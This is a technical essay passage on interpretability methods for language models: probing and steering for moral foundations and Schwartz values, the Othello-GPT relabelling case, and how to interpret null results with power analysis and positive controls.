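If probes recover one scheme better than another, that doesn't show that the model uses it. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained Universal Dependencies (UD) probes on 32 models and also tested whether each model gave grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. Across all test sentences, a model's probe score did not significantly predict its grammar score. Even when the probe found the link that seemed to matter for a sentence, such as the one between subject and verb, its success matched the model's only 40 to 60 percent of the time.

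The comparison also shows only which of the tested schemes fits the model better. A third scheme might fit better than both UD and SUD. Or the model's representations might match UD for prepositions and SUD for auxiliaries, and then the overall result would depend on how common each type of word is in the test sentences. Testing more schemes helps, but people have to write them first, unless the researcher uses a method such as latent subclass learning, in which the probe forms its own classes.

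## Comparing a theory's structure with the model's: the case of moral foundations

Theories of morality, like theories of grammar, make claims about how their categories relate. Moral Foundations Theory (MFT) groups care and fairness as individualizing foundations, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as binding ones. Some versions also include a liberty foundation. Checking whether a model's directions for these foundations group the same way is a harder test of the theory than decoding each foundation. A probe can learn almost any consistent labeling, even one from a mistaken theory, but such a theory is unlikely to predict correctly which directions lie close together.

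Two studies from 2026 ran tests of this kind and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found no evidence of the grouping, and clusters formed without labels hardly matched the foundations. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) concluded that models organize moral concepts much as people do, and that this supports the view that morality has several separate sources.

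### Angles, clusters and agreement

The weights of a linear probe form a direction in activation space, so researchers can compare two concepts by the angle between their directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose the direction for care is (1, 2, 0) and the direction for fairness is (1, 0, 2). They share the first entry, and each has another entry of its own. The product u·v is 1 and both lengths are √5, so the cosine is 1/5, or 0.2. The shared entry also makes up a fifth of each direction's squared length. With thousands of entries, two random directions nearly always have a cosine close to 0.

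Clustering sorts items by similarity without using labels. Hierarchical clustering joins the two closest items, then keeps joining the closest groups until they form a tree. K-means divides the items into k clusters so that each item is as close as possible to the center of its cluster.

To check whether clusters of sentences match the foundations, a researcher can compute the mutual information between clusters c and foundation labels f:

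MI = Σ P(c, f) log [P(c, f) / (P(c) P(f))]

P(c, f) is the share of sentences that are in cluster c and have label f, while P(c) and P(f) are the shares for the cluster and the label alone. If clusters and labels are unrelated, P(c, f) equals P(c) P(f), so every logarithm is zero. In a small sample, though, even random clusters match the labels a little by luck. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects for this:

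AMI = (MI − average MI of random clusters) / (maximum MI − average MI of random clusters)

The maximum is usually the average of two entropies, −Σ P(c) log P(c) for the clusters and −Σ P(f) log P(f) for the labels. AMI is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random clusters.

A category can be easy to decode and still have an AMI of about zero. Suppose each activation has two entries. The first is 5 if the sentence is about work and −5 if it is about home. The second is 1 for care and −1 for fairness, and all four combinations are equally common. A probe can use the second entry to tell care from fairness without error. But k-means with two clusters will separate work from home, because that split puts the sentences closest to their cluster centers. Each cluster will then be half care and half fairness.

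### Six foundations in three OLMo models

Reblitz-Richardson studied the open language models OLMo-2 1B, OLMo-2 7B and OLMoE-1B-7B. For each of the six foundations, another language model wrote 40 pairs of sentences based on handwritten examples. One sentence in each pair had moral content, and the other was neutral but similar in topic, length and syntax. For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe on 32 pairs to tell the moral sentences from the neutral ones, then tested it on the other eight.

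In OLMo-2 1B, every probe was 100 percent accurate at one or more layers, and the lowest score at any layer was 87.5 percent. With only 16 test sentences, a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of 79 percent. A bigger problem is that no probe had to distinguish one foundation from another. The probe for care could have scored 100 percent by detecting any moral content.

The angles between the probes are better evidence of whether all six detected the same general signal. If they had, their cosines would be near 1. At layer 7 the average cosine was 0.26, and every pair was between 0.19 and 0.33. Six probes for non-moral concepts (sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic) averaged 0.013. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the foundations as distinct concepts with a shared moral component.

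The comparison with non-moral concepts is too easy a test, because the foundations are all kinds of moral concern, while tense and sentiment have no subject in common. Probes for six kinds of illness would make a fairer comparison, because they would presumably share a medical component too. Reblitz-Richardson also points out that the shared component could be emotional rather than moral, since the battery included no emotional sentences with matched neutral partners.

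A cosine well below 1 also doesn't show that two concepts are distinct. Each probe had 2,048 weights and only 64 training sentences, so its direction is very noisy. A useful baseline would be six probes trained on separate random mixtures of all the moral sentences. If the cosines between those probes also averaged about 0.26, we could learn nothing about the foundations from the angles.

Reblitz-Richardson resampled the training pairs and found cosines of about 0.8 between the new directions and the originals, but the resamples reuse most of the same sentences. In OLMo-2 7B, directions from an independent source, 30 published vignettes, had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the directions for the same foundations from the generated sentences. Under the same method, directions for *different* foundations within the generated set had an average cosine of 0.41, although using the same neutral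 sentences for every foundation raises that figure. A direction seems to depend at least as much on the source of the sentences as on the foundation.

Reblitz-Richardson clustered the activations of the moral sentences in OLMo-2 7B. The AMI with the foundation labels peaked at 0.032 and was near zero at most layers. If there were two equally common labels and two clusters, an AMI of 0.032 would mean that about 60 percent of the sentences were in the matching cluster, compared with 50 percent by chance. Two clusters that followed the individualizing/binding grouping perfectly would have an AMI of about 0.56 with the six foundations. So neither the foundations nor the grouping seems to be a major division in these activations.

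In *Morality is Non-Binary*, Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024) found a similar result for tweets, using sentence embeddings (vectors that summarize whole sentences). Moral clusters were visible after training with MFT labels, but not after further training without labels.

Reblitz-Richardson also looked at 15 kinds of dilemma, one for each pair of foundations. For example, a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller has to choose between care and authority. The directions for two kinds of dilemma had an average cosine of 0.273 if they shared a foundation and 0.196 if they didn't (p = 0.0001). This fits the idea that the model represents dilemmas partly as combinations of foundations. But a language model wrote the dilemmas to order, and two kinds that involve care may have similar directions simply because both mention patients and pain.

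### Why the test of the grouping could not succeed

To test the grouping, Reblitz-Richardson counted liberty as individualizing, which gives two groups of three. The statistic is the average cosine within the groups minus the average cosine between them. At layer 7 it was 0.005. An exact permutation test compares this with the result for every other way of dividing the six foundations into two groups of three. There are

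6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

ways to choose the first group. Choosing care, fairness and liberty gives the same division as choosing loyalty, authority and sanctity, so only ten divisions are distinct. The p-value is the share of these ten whose statistic is at least as large as the theory's. The theory's own division always counts, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/10, or 0.10.

Even a model that followed the theory perfectly would therefore miss the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The p-values in OLMo-2 1B were between 0.40 and 0.80. Running the test at more layers doesn't solve the problem, because the layers process the same sentences and their directions are similar. A theory with more concepts would solve it. For example, eight concepts can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.029.

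Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this limit and the lack of a positive control. Such a control could use six concepts with an obvious grouping, such as three animals and three vehicles, again with 32 pairs of sentences each. If the obvious division didn't rank first among the ten, the method would be too noisy to find a moral grouping either.

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, reports that the original grouping had five foundations and that liberty was added later. At layer 7, the clustering tree has care and fairness on one branch and loyalty, authority, liberty and sanctity on the other, which is exactly the original grouping if liberty is left out.

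We can redo the test for the original five foundations using the cosines that Reblitz-Richardson prints for three layers. There are again ten possible divisions, this time into a pair and a trio. The original grouping ranks first at layer 0, where the directions are less stable, and second at layers 7 and 15. The resulting p-values of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.20 are too high to establish the grouping, but 0.10 is the lowest this test can give. "No evidence of the grouping" therefore fairly describes only the version that includes liberty.

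Reblitz-Richardson also emphasizes that care and sanctity fall in the same cluster at 10 of 16 layers, and suggests that both are about protection. But their cosine at layer 7 is 0.229, below the average of 0.262, while loyalty and authority have the highest cosine, 0.329. Care and sanctity may cluster together mainly because the other foundations are closer to one another. In the five-foundation version, the division that beats the original grouping at layers 7 and 15 has care and sanctity on one side and fairness, loyalty and authority on the other.

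### Fourteen models and posts from Reddit

Yu and colleagues found much the same pattern in other models. They studied base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families. They built their directions from vignettes psychologists had written for MFT. In one, a student copies a classmate's answers (fairness), and in another, a girl takes the car against her father's orders (authority). They used a language model to expand the set to about 200 vignettes per foundation. Each foundation's direction was the average activation for its vignettes minus the average for vignettes about harmless breaches of convention, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone.

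The researchers then took Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation and measured how far each post's activation extended along each direction. In all seven base models, posts about a foundation tended to score higher than the non-moral comparison posts. The median AUC across these models was only 0.61 for authority, the best foundation, and 0.56 for loyalty, the worst, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance, although Yu and colleagues call the foundations highly separable. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the layer for each foundation by how well it separated these same posts in the expected order. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the comparison posts scored higher at a third of the layers, averaged over the foundations. Instruction tuning reduced this to 4 percent.

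An appendix gives the distance between the posts for each pair of foundations, in units close to standard deviations. Loyalty and authority were close in all 14 models, 0.06 to 0.27 apart. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, and sanctity was far from the other four in 12. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models do not reproduce the individualizing/binding grouping. Instead, care and sanctity each stand apart, and fairness, loyalty and authority form a group.

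This matches the best division of the five foundations at two of the three OLMo layers. Park and colleagues also found a similar division in their embeddings after training with labels. Care had an average similarity of 0.50 with purity but only 0.25 with fairness, and the virtue most similar to fairness was authority (0.43).

Yu and colleagues suggest that fairness, loyalty and authority are close because pretraining and alignment both reward compliance. Alignment can't be the main reason, since six of the seven base models already had fairness closer to authority than to care. The texts may explain more, because many of the tweets that Park and colleagues used were about protests and an election, where people tend to discuss justice and the authorities together.

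In four of the models, Yu and colleagues also selected the ten SAE features closest to each foundation's direction at each layer they examined. GPT-5.1 described the texts that most activated each feature and assigned the feature to one of the five foundations or to none, and five people who knew MFT checked the assignments. Some features are informative. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, has separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress. But with only MFT's categories to choose from, GPT-5.1 assigned a feature for assistants' job titles to authority and one for low-calorie food to care. It assigned no features to loyalty with high confidence.

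### Steering with moral directions

To test whether the directions affect behavior, Yu and colleagues had the models answer the revised MFT questionnaire while they added a foundation's direction to the activation at the last token. The strength ranged up to 20 percent of the activation's typical length, in either direction. For each question they computed the expected rating on a five-point scale:

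expected rating = Σ t × P(t), for t from 1 to 5

where P(t) is the probability the model gives to answering t. In 68 of 70 cases (five foundations in 14 models), the rating for the foundation rose almost in a straight line with the strength. The effects were moderate. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the slope was 1.42, so the strongest push raised the rating by about 0.28 points. Directions built from the ten SAE features had a larger effect than the original directions in 17 of 20 cases.

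The count of 68 is less impressive given how Yu and colleagues chose the layer. They tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest rise among those with a good linear fit. Most smooth responses are close to a straight line over a short range, and a random direction should raise a given score about half the time. With dozens of layers to try, a random direction might well pass too, but Yu and colleagues don't report how often random directions pass. They also scored only the foundation they were steering, so adding the care direction may have raised ratings on every question, not just those about care.

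Reblitz-Richardson did compare steering's effect on the steered foundation with its effect on the others in OLMo-2 7B. The difference grew from 0.08 to 3.59 as the steering strength rose from 1 to 20, which suggests that the directions are at least partly specific. This experiment didn't include random directions either, and the largest effects came at strengths that push activations well outside their normal range.

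### The same theory at every stage

Yu and colleagues interpret their results as support for moral pluralism, the view that morality has several sources, over Gray and Schein's view that it has a single source, perceived harm. But the categories came from MFT at every stage. Psychologists wrote the vignettes to fit the foundations, annotators labeled the posts with them, and MFT's own researchers wrote the questionnaire. These materials can be consistent with one another even if the foundations are an arbitrary way to sort wrongs, as long as everyone applied similar definitions.

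Suppose we sorted wrongs by where they happen: at home, at school, at work, in church or on a sports field. Vignettes for each place would give us five directions. These would probably pick out posts about the same places, and adding them might change a model's answers about how serious bad behavior is there, but nobody would conclude from this that morality has five sources.

The distances between loyalty and authority show that the models also don't clearly separate all five foundations. To decide between pluralism and the harm account, researchers would have to measure harm separately. For example, they could add the sanctity direction while a model judges an impure act, and ask it how wrong and how harmful the act is. If the model then judged the act more wrong but no more harmful, that would count against harm as the only source of moral judgment, at least in the model.

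Yu and colleagues built a direction that points from authority toward care, and chose the layer using only the MFT questionnaire. They then went outside MFT and gave the models a questionnaire based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values and a question about political views. Moving toward care should raise the scores for universalism, benevolence and their average, self-transcendence. It should also lower tradition, conformity and the broader conservation score, and make the political answer more liberal. The numbers of correct predictions were as follows.

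| Models | Developer's country | Schwartz values | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (4 models) | United States | 24 of 24 | 0 of 4 |
| Mistral (2) | France | 6 of 12 | 1 of 2 |
| Qwen2.5 (6) | China | 31 of 36 | 3 of 6 |
| Qwen3 (2) | China | 3 of 12 | 0 of 2 |

Of the 84 predictions for the Schwartz values, 64 (76 percent) were correct, but the predictions aren't all independent, because two of the six scores combine others. The results by model are stronger evidence. Eight models got all six signs right and only one, the base version of Mistral, got all six wrong, whereas these outcomes should be about equally common if the direction had nothing to do with the values. The test is only partly independent of MFT, since conformity is largely about obeying rules and so overlaps with authority. The political question gave the expected result in only 4 of 14 models, which provides no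 support.

Yu and colleagues planned to compare models from Western and Chinese developers to interpret cultural differences, but they report results only for individual models. By these counts, the Western models got 83 percent of the Schwartz signs right and the Chinese models 71 percent. The gap comes from the two Qwen3 models, since Qwen2.5 scored 86 percent. A developer's country is also a poor proxy for culture when the vignettes and posts are all in English.

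### A theory with more relations to test

Schwartz's theory makes more detailed predictions than MFT. It arranges values in a circle, with compatible ones such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting ones such as self-direction and conformity on opposite sides. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart. The predicted similarity of two values is the cosine of the angle between them, so there are 190 predictions, one for each pair, to compare with the model's directions.

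In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, methods that derive a direction from differences in activations fitted the circle moderately well, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.51. Methods that optimize a direction for its effect on the output reached only 0.03 to 0.12, although they steered the model about as well. A direction can therefore change behavior as intended without relating to other directions as the theory predicts. Instruction tuning lowered the best correlation from 0.51 to 0.33.

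The p-value for the best result, below 10⁻¹³, is too small because the test treats the 190 pairs as independent when they come from only 20 directions. Randomly reassigning the 20 value names would give a fairer p-value. Abootorabi and colleagues also tried the revised foundations, grouping care and equality together and the other four together, and the activation-based methods again fitted better. But there are only 15 ways to choose two foundations out of six, so an exact test of that grouping can't give a p-value below 1/15, or about 0.067.

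Other work on Schwartz's values gives mixed support. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compared a model's directions for values it expresses on its own with those for values it expresses when prompted. The part common to both reproduced Schwartz's circle for ten values, but the part that differed did not. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) found that values in the same group had similar directions, but so did some opposites, such as security and self-direction. Opposites often concern the same subject, as "hot" and "cold" both concern temperature, and cosine similarity may reflect that shared subject more than the conflict.

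### How both studies can be right

The two MFT studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Neither found the individualizing/binding grouping in the form it tested. Yu and colleagues show that a model's activations contain some information about the foundations, while the clustering by Reblitz-Richardson shows that the foundations are not the main source of variation in activations. In the toy example with work and home, both statements are true of the same activations. Adding (0, 1) in that example would push a sentence toward care, so steering can succeed even when care and fairness are not the main division.

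Failing to find the grouping in a model doesn't necessarily show that models differ from people either. In people, the grouping means that Americans who care more about loyalty also tend to care more about authority, not that loyalty and authority are similar concepts. Cosines and distances between posts measure how similarly a model represents two kinds of text. A model could contain accurate information about which Americans value authority and still represent fairness and authority as closely related subjects.

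Comparing the judgments of many models is closer to what psychologists do when they compare many people. Kirgis had 21 models rate how wrong the acts in 116 vignettes were, and correlated the models' average ratings for each pair of foundations. The strongest correlations were among the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and sanctity), as the theory predicts. The theory also groups care and fairness together as individualizing foundations, but these were not strongly correlated, and care correlated with sanctity and authority instead. The sample is small, however, and models from the same company tend to give similar answers. The relations between foundations also vary across human societies, so a model that lacks the grouping may not be unusual.

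### Data from other moral vocabularies

A better test would need moral concepts from outside MFT, such as filial piety in the Confucian tradition. Filial piety includes looking after one's parents, obeying them and honoring the family, which MFT would divide among care, authority and loyalty. A researcher could collect texts about filial piety written in Chinese by Chinese speakers, derive a direction from them, and then measure how much of this direction a combination of the three MFT directions can reproduce.

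Reblitz-Richardson used this measure for dilemmas. On average, a dilemma's two foundations accounted for 12 percent of the squared length of the dilemma's direction, compared with 4 percent for unrelated foundations. A low figure for filial piety could mean that the model represents it as a separate concept, or just that the directions are noisy. To tell these apart, the researcher could derive a second direction from other texts about filial piety. If the two filial piety directions were very similar but had little overlap with MFT's, noise would be unlikely to explain the low figure.

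Researchers could also make the comparison without a list of moral categories. They could give people in several countries 60 short descriptions of acts and ask how morally similar each pair is. They could then compare the ratings for all 1,770 pairs with the distances between a model's representations of the same acts. The ratings could reveal a concern that no existing theory includes. They would also show how well the judgments of people in one country predict those of people in another, which is a more realistic standard for a model than a perfect match.

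## Reading a negative result

Suppose a researcher collects texts about filial piety, trains a probe to separate them from texts about other duties, and gets an AUC of 0.55 on 100 new texts. Random scoring would do at least that well about one time in five, so the test has failed to find the concept. The model may have no concept of filial piety, but several other explanations would also account for the score, and most of them concern the experiment rather than the model.

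| Explanation | A check that would expose it |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't make the distinction | See whether its output changes when only the concept changes |
| The labels are inconsistent | Have several people label the texts independently and measure how often they agree |
| The material leaves out what carries the concept | Ask people who know the concept to sort the same material |
| The probe is too simple, or reads the wrong layer or the wrong point in the text | Try a nonlinear probe, every layer and other positions |
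| The sample is too small | Work out how strong a signal the test would have detected |
| The model divides the subject differently | Relabel the same inputs under a rival scheme |

### Labels and material

Inconsistent labels pull the AUC toward 0.5 even if the probe is perfect. If annotators give a share e of the texts the wrong label at random, and the two classes are equally large, then

measured AUC = e + (1 − 2e) × true AUC

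If 30 percent of the labels are wrong, a perfect probe scores only 0.7. Two annotators who each made that many independent errors would agree on 58 percent of the texts, barely more than the 50 percent expected from coin tosses, so measuring agreement would reveal the problem.

The labels can also be correct while most of the texts contain nothing to detect. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) trained probes for gender, race, religion and age on six language models. When every sentence had a marker such as "man" or "woman", the AUC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When only 30 percent of the sentences had a marker and the rest had random labels, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

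Most of this drop is arithmetic. Draw one text from each class, and let α be the share of texts with a marker. A very good probe ranks the two correctly if at least one has a marker, and otherwise it can only guess:

AUC = α² + 2α(1 − α) + (1 − α)²/2

For α = 0.3 this is 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755. Under Hai and Li's assumptions, no classifier can do better, so a more powerful probe wouldn't help. A researcher who labeled whole novels as Confucian, when only a few passages in each concern parents, would have the same problem.

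A search may also find nothing because the concept never varies by itself in the data. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that what researchers can identify depends on the variations they try. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of those data can separate them. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetized, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Likewise, if a search for ragas finds nothing using clips of plain scales, that doesn't show how the model would respond to a performance.

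### A null that depended on the labels

Research on the board game Othello provides a clear case of a model that divides the subject differently. Two players, Black and White, place discs on 64 squares. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves with legal ones, then used probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, with about 75 percent accuracy in every layer, according to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023). A probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the color of the others would do almost as well, at about 73 percent over a whole game. Nonlinear probes did far better, with error rates as low as 1.7 to 4.6 percent in the deeper layers, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025).

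*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) kept the linear probe but relabelled each square as "mine" (holding a disc of the player about to move), "yours" (holding an opponent's disc) or empty. The linear probes were highly accurate by layer 4, and changing the activations along the probes' directions changed which moves the model predicted.

To see why the labels mattered so much, let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when m × t = 1. A linear probe that reads m and t gives the score w₁m + w₂t + b. The scores for the two black cases, (m, t) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2b. The scores for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), also add up to 2b, so the probe can't give both black cases positive scores and both white cases negative ones. A nonlinear probe can,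 because it can in effect multiply m by t.

The model's representation of the board is simple and suits the task, since whether a move is legal depends on whose discs are where. A researcher who tried only linear probes with color labels might have concluded that the model doesn't keep track of the board. Adding a nonlinear probe would have corrected that mistake but suggested that the representation was complicated.

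Training separate linear probes for Black's turns and White's turns would have revealed that the model represents ownership rather than color, because the two match within each set of turns. The same method could work for music. If a model represents notes by their distance from the tonic, as Indian theory does, a linear probe for Western note names might fail on recordings in many keys but succeed within any one key.

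Nonlinear probes need a lot of data, though. The study that relabeled the squares had 3.5 million games for training. Hai and Li found that with 300 sentences, a small neural network usually did slightly worse than a linear probe, and it was better by more than 0.005 in only 4 of 72 settings. Scanning the layers was more useful. When 30 percent of the sentences had markers, the last layer was never the best, and choosing the best layer raised the AUC by 0.01 to 0.06. But each additional layer tested is another chance of a false positive, so the researcher has to correct for the number of layers tested.

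### Equal scores, different activations

Even a probe that works well ignores most of the activation. It uses x only through w·x + b, so two activations x and x′ get the same score whenever

w·(x − x′) = 0

For example, a probe with w = (2, −1, 0) and b = −1 gives both (1.5, 0.5, 3) and (2.5, 2.5, −40) a score of 1.5. Activations with 5,376 entries can differ in 5,375 independent directions without changing the score. A probe with twelve scores, one for each note name, still leaves at least 5,364 such directions.

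Even if a probe gives two ragas the same probabilities, the model may represent them differently, and later layers may use the difference. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for the set of hypotheses that the available tests can't tell apart. A negative result usually rules out some hypotheses in this set but leaves many.

If two inputs produce identical activations everywhere that later layers read, the model can't respond to them differently. For example, if a music model receives each pitch rounded to the nearest semitone, it can't distinguish the third note of rast from the nearest piano note. Conversely, if a model's output reliably changes when only the concept changes, its activations must differ somewhere, even if many probes have failed to find the difference. Testing the model's behavior is therefore a very good way to check whether a concept that seems to be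 missing really is.

### How much a null should change our minds

Let d be the detection rate, the probability that the test finds the concept if the model has it, and let f be the false-positive rate, the probability that the test "finds" it if the model doesn't. By Bayes' rule,

P(absent | null) = (1 − f) P(absent) / [(1 − f) P(absent) + (1 − d) P(present)]

Suppose the concept seems equally likely to be present or absent before the test, and the false positive rate f is 5 percent. If the detection rate is 60 percent, a null result raises the probability of absence to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.2), or 0.70. If the detection rate is 95 percent, it rises to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.025), or 0.95. The answer also depends on the prior probability. A model trained on a lot of Chinese text probably has some representation of filial piety, so the researcher might start with a 20 percent probability of absence.

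| Detection rate | Probability of absence after a null, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.83 |

The test of the individualizing/binding grouping in OLMo could not have reached significance even if the model had that grouping, so the negative result should not have changed anyone's estimate of whether it does.

For a probe, the detection rate depends on how strong the signal is and how many examples there are. If scores are unrelated to labels, the AUC on new examples varies around 0.5 with standard deviation

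σ = √[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₀)]

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With 50 of each, σ is 0.058. A one-sided test at the 5 percent level would detect a true AUC of 0.61 about 60 percent of the time, and the true AUC would have to be about 0.69 for the detection rate to reach 95 percent. With 300 texts instead of 100, an AUC of 0.61 would be enough.

These figures apply to one fixed probe and one set of new texts. Researchers often use cross-validation instead, in which each part of the data serves once as the test set, and this makes the AUC vary more. Hai and Li multiplied σ by 1.4 to allow for it, which roughly doubles the number of texts needed. They also found that dividing the same data in five different ways and treating the results as five independent experiments raises the false-positive rate from the intended 5 percent to between 22 and 37 percent.

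The choice of baseline affects both rates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compared probes on trained models with probes on 100 copies with randomly reset weights. In one experiment, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than this baseline, because some of what a probe reads is already in the input. A probe can therefore score well above chance and still give a null result about what the model learned.

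### Planting a concept

The formula for σ gives only an estimate, because a real experiment also has to train the probe and choose a layer. To measure the detection rate directly, a researcher can plant a concept:

1. Take the real activations and shuffle their labels, so that any genuine signal disappears.
2. Choose a random direction and add a small multiple of it to every activation labeled 1.
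3. Run the whole procedure, including the choice of layer.
4. Repeat this 200 times with new labels and directions, and count how often the test finds the planted concept.

If it succeeds 190 times, the detection rate is about 95 percent for a signal of that strength. Running the procedure without the second step measures the false-positive rate.

Choosing the strength is the hard part. A reasonable standard is the difference between the two classes of a related concept that the model demonstrably uses, such as gratitude, measured in the same units. Small pilot studies tend to give too high a value. In *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), a study of steering models toward empathy, one effect shrank from 1.38 points to 0.62 when the sample grew from 8 to 50.

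*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) tested whether 15 measurements of a partly trained small transformer help to find one from another training run that will react the same way to a change in training. The measurements seemed to improve the matching by 16.1 percent. But the improvement was at least as large in 30 percent of the runs in which Truong had shuffled the part of the measurements that simpler statistics couldn't predict. To interpret this null result, Truong added a known signal at increasing strengths. Detection became reliable at a strength of 0.710, on a scale where the real measurements scored 0.092.

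Truong takes this as evidence that the test was not simply insensitive. It does count against a strong signal, but any signal in the real measurements is almost eight times weaker than the test could reliably detect. Truong makes no claim about signals below that threshold.

A planted direction also tests only whether the search can find concepts represented as directions. The linear probes for Othello colors might have found nearly every planted direction and would still have missed the colors. A more demanding control is to train a copy of the model on texts about an invented duty, confirm from its answers that it has learned the duty, and then search for the duty with the same procedure.

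Tests that change activations need positive controls as well. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examined 405 SAE features, each strongly associated with a particular next word. Removing a feature from the activations specifically worsened predictions of its word in 45 percent of cases, compared with 0.5 percent for similar features associated with other words. The other 55 percent might have no such effect, or the test might have missed it. As a positive control, the researchers removed directions that, by their calculations, should influence each word. The test detected 90 percent of these directions at the two layers tested in Pythia-160M. At the two layers tested in Pythia-410M, removing them often had the wrong effect, so null results there can't be interpreted.

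At the layers where the control worked, 40 percent of features passed. The test detected 90 percent of the control directions and gave almost no false positives, which suggests that about 44 percent of the features at those layers (0.40/0.90) have the effect. The true share could be higher if features are harder to detect than the control directions. The result also depends on the kind of intervention. Across all 405 features, 65 percent passed a different test, in which the researchers activated a feature where it is normally inactive.

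Human judges can be insensitive in the same way. In *Detection != Reliable Control*, six volunteers compared the models' ordinary answers with steered ones. They first judged calibration pairs that the researchers had built to differ, and as a panel they failed to order them correctly. Their verdicts on the real answers (16 for the ordinary version, 13 for the steered one and 19 ties) are therefore no evidence that steering had no effect.

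### *Before the Choice*

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) ran into several of these problems in one series of experiments on whether a language model that is about to choose one of two routes represents the route it will reject. Each prompt described a small network of states in which two opening moves, A and B, led along separate branches to different rewards. The model had to answer with the letter of the better move.

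Sion first checked that the model could do the task, because a negative result from a model that was guessing would be hard to interpret. Three models got only 55 to 61 percent of the easier problems right, so Sion excluded them. Google's Gemma-4-31B-it solved all 60 easier problems and 48 of the 60 harder ones.

The probe had to pick out the second state on the rejected branch from six candidates. Sion fixed the probe and the criterion for success in advance and ran the test once, on 293 sealed pairs of problems from 200 families of related problems. A pair counted as a success only if the probe was right about both problems. Guessing would achieve this about 2.8 percent of the time (1 in 36). The probe succeeded on 2.0 percent of pairs, and a classifier that had only some simple features of the text and the model's answer succeeded on 19.5 percent, so the probe did not meet the criterion.

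Sion's negative result isn't evidence about whether the model represents the rejected route, even though the model was competent and the test was preregistered, because the probe couldn't read names. It compared the activation with a fixed vector for each candidate's name. Sion went back to the development data to find out whether the instrument or the representation was at fault, and found that the probe couldn't reliably identify even states that the prompt stated outright. Simpler probes could read the model's choice from its activations with 97 to 100 percent accuracy.

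Sion replaced the fixed vectors with the model's activations at the points where the prompt mentions the candidates, and success on pairs rose to 69 percent. This positive result was no better as evidence, because only two states were possible at that depth, one on each branch. A decoder could identify the state on the chosen branch and output the other, a strategy that succeeded on 82 percent of pairs.

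The next design ruled out this shortcut. The rejected branch now split in two, and the two problems in a pair differed only in which continuation led to a reward. The model's choice was the same in both problems, and the activations that represented the candidates were bit-for-bit identical, so a decoder that used only these would be right half the time. Sion also replaced the scoring rule before collecting the data, because simulations had shown that the planned rule could give a false positive every time. The planned rule assumed that guessing gets both problems in a pair right a quarter of the time, but a decoder that always gives opposite answers to the two problems gets both right half the time by guessing.

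In the first run, the probe identified the right continuation 47.9 percent of the time. Sion called this result inconclusive because the probe also failed a positive control. The control was to identify the first state on the chosen branch, and the probe scored 39.9 percent when it needed 80. With more data and a different layer, the control score rose to 88.6 percent. The probe then identified the right continuation 75.6 percent of the time for the chosen branch and 52.1 percent of the time for the rejected branch (p = 0.18).

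This last null result is much more informative than the preregistered one. Its 95 percent interval, 48.0 to 55.7 percent, makes a signal as strong as the one for the chosen branch unlikely, but an advantage of a few points is still plausible. The comparison between the branches isn't entirely fair, though, because the control for the chosen branch included problems in which the candidates' activations differed. When Sion allowed the activations to differ for the rejected branch too, by moving the relevant rules earlier in the prompt, the score rose to 70.3 percent. So the activations contain information about the rejected branch under some conditions.

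Sion considered one more test, with about 600 new families, but didn't run it. Sion calculated that the test would detect a true advantage of 2 points only about 35 percent of the time. By the table above, a negative result would have raised the probability of absence from 0.5 to only 0.59.

### Defect or difference

Suppose a null result holds up under all these checks and the model really doesn't make a distinction that people make. Whether this is a fault depends on what the model is for.

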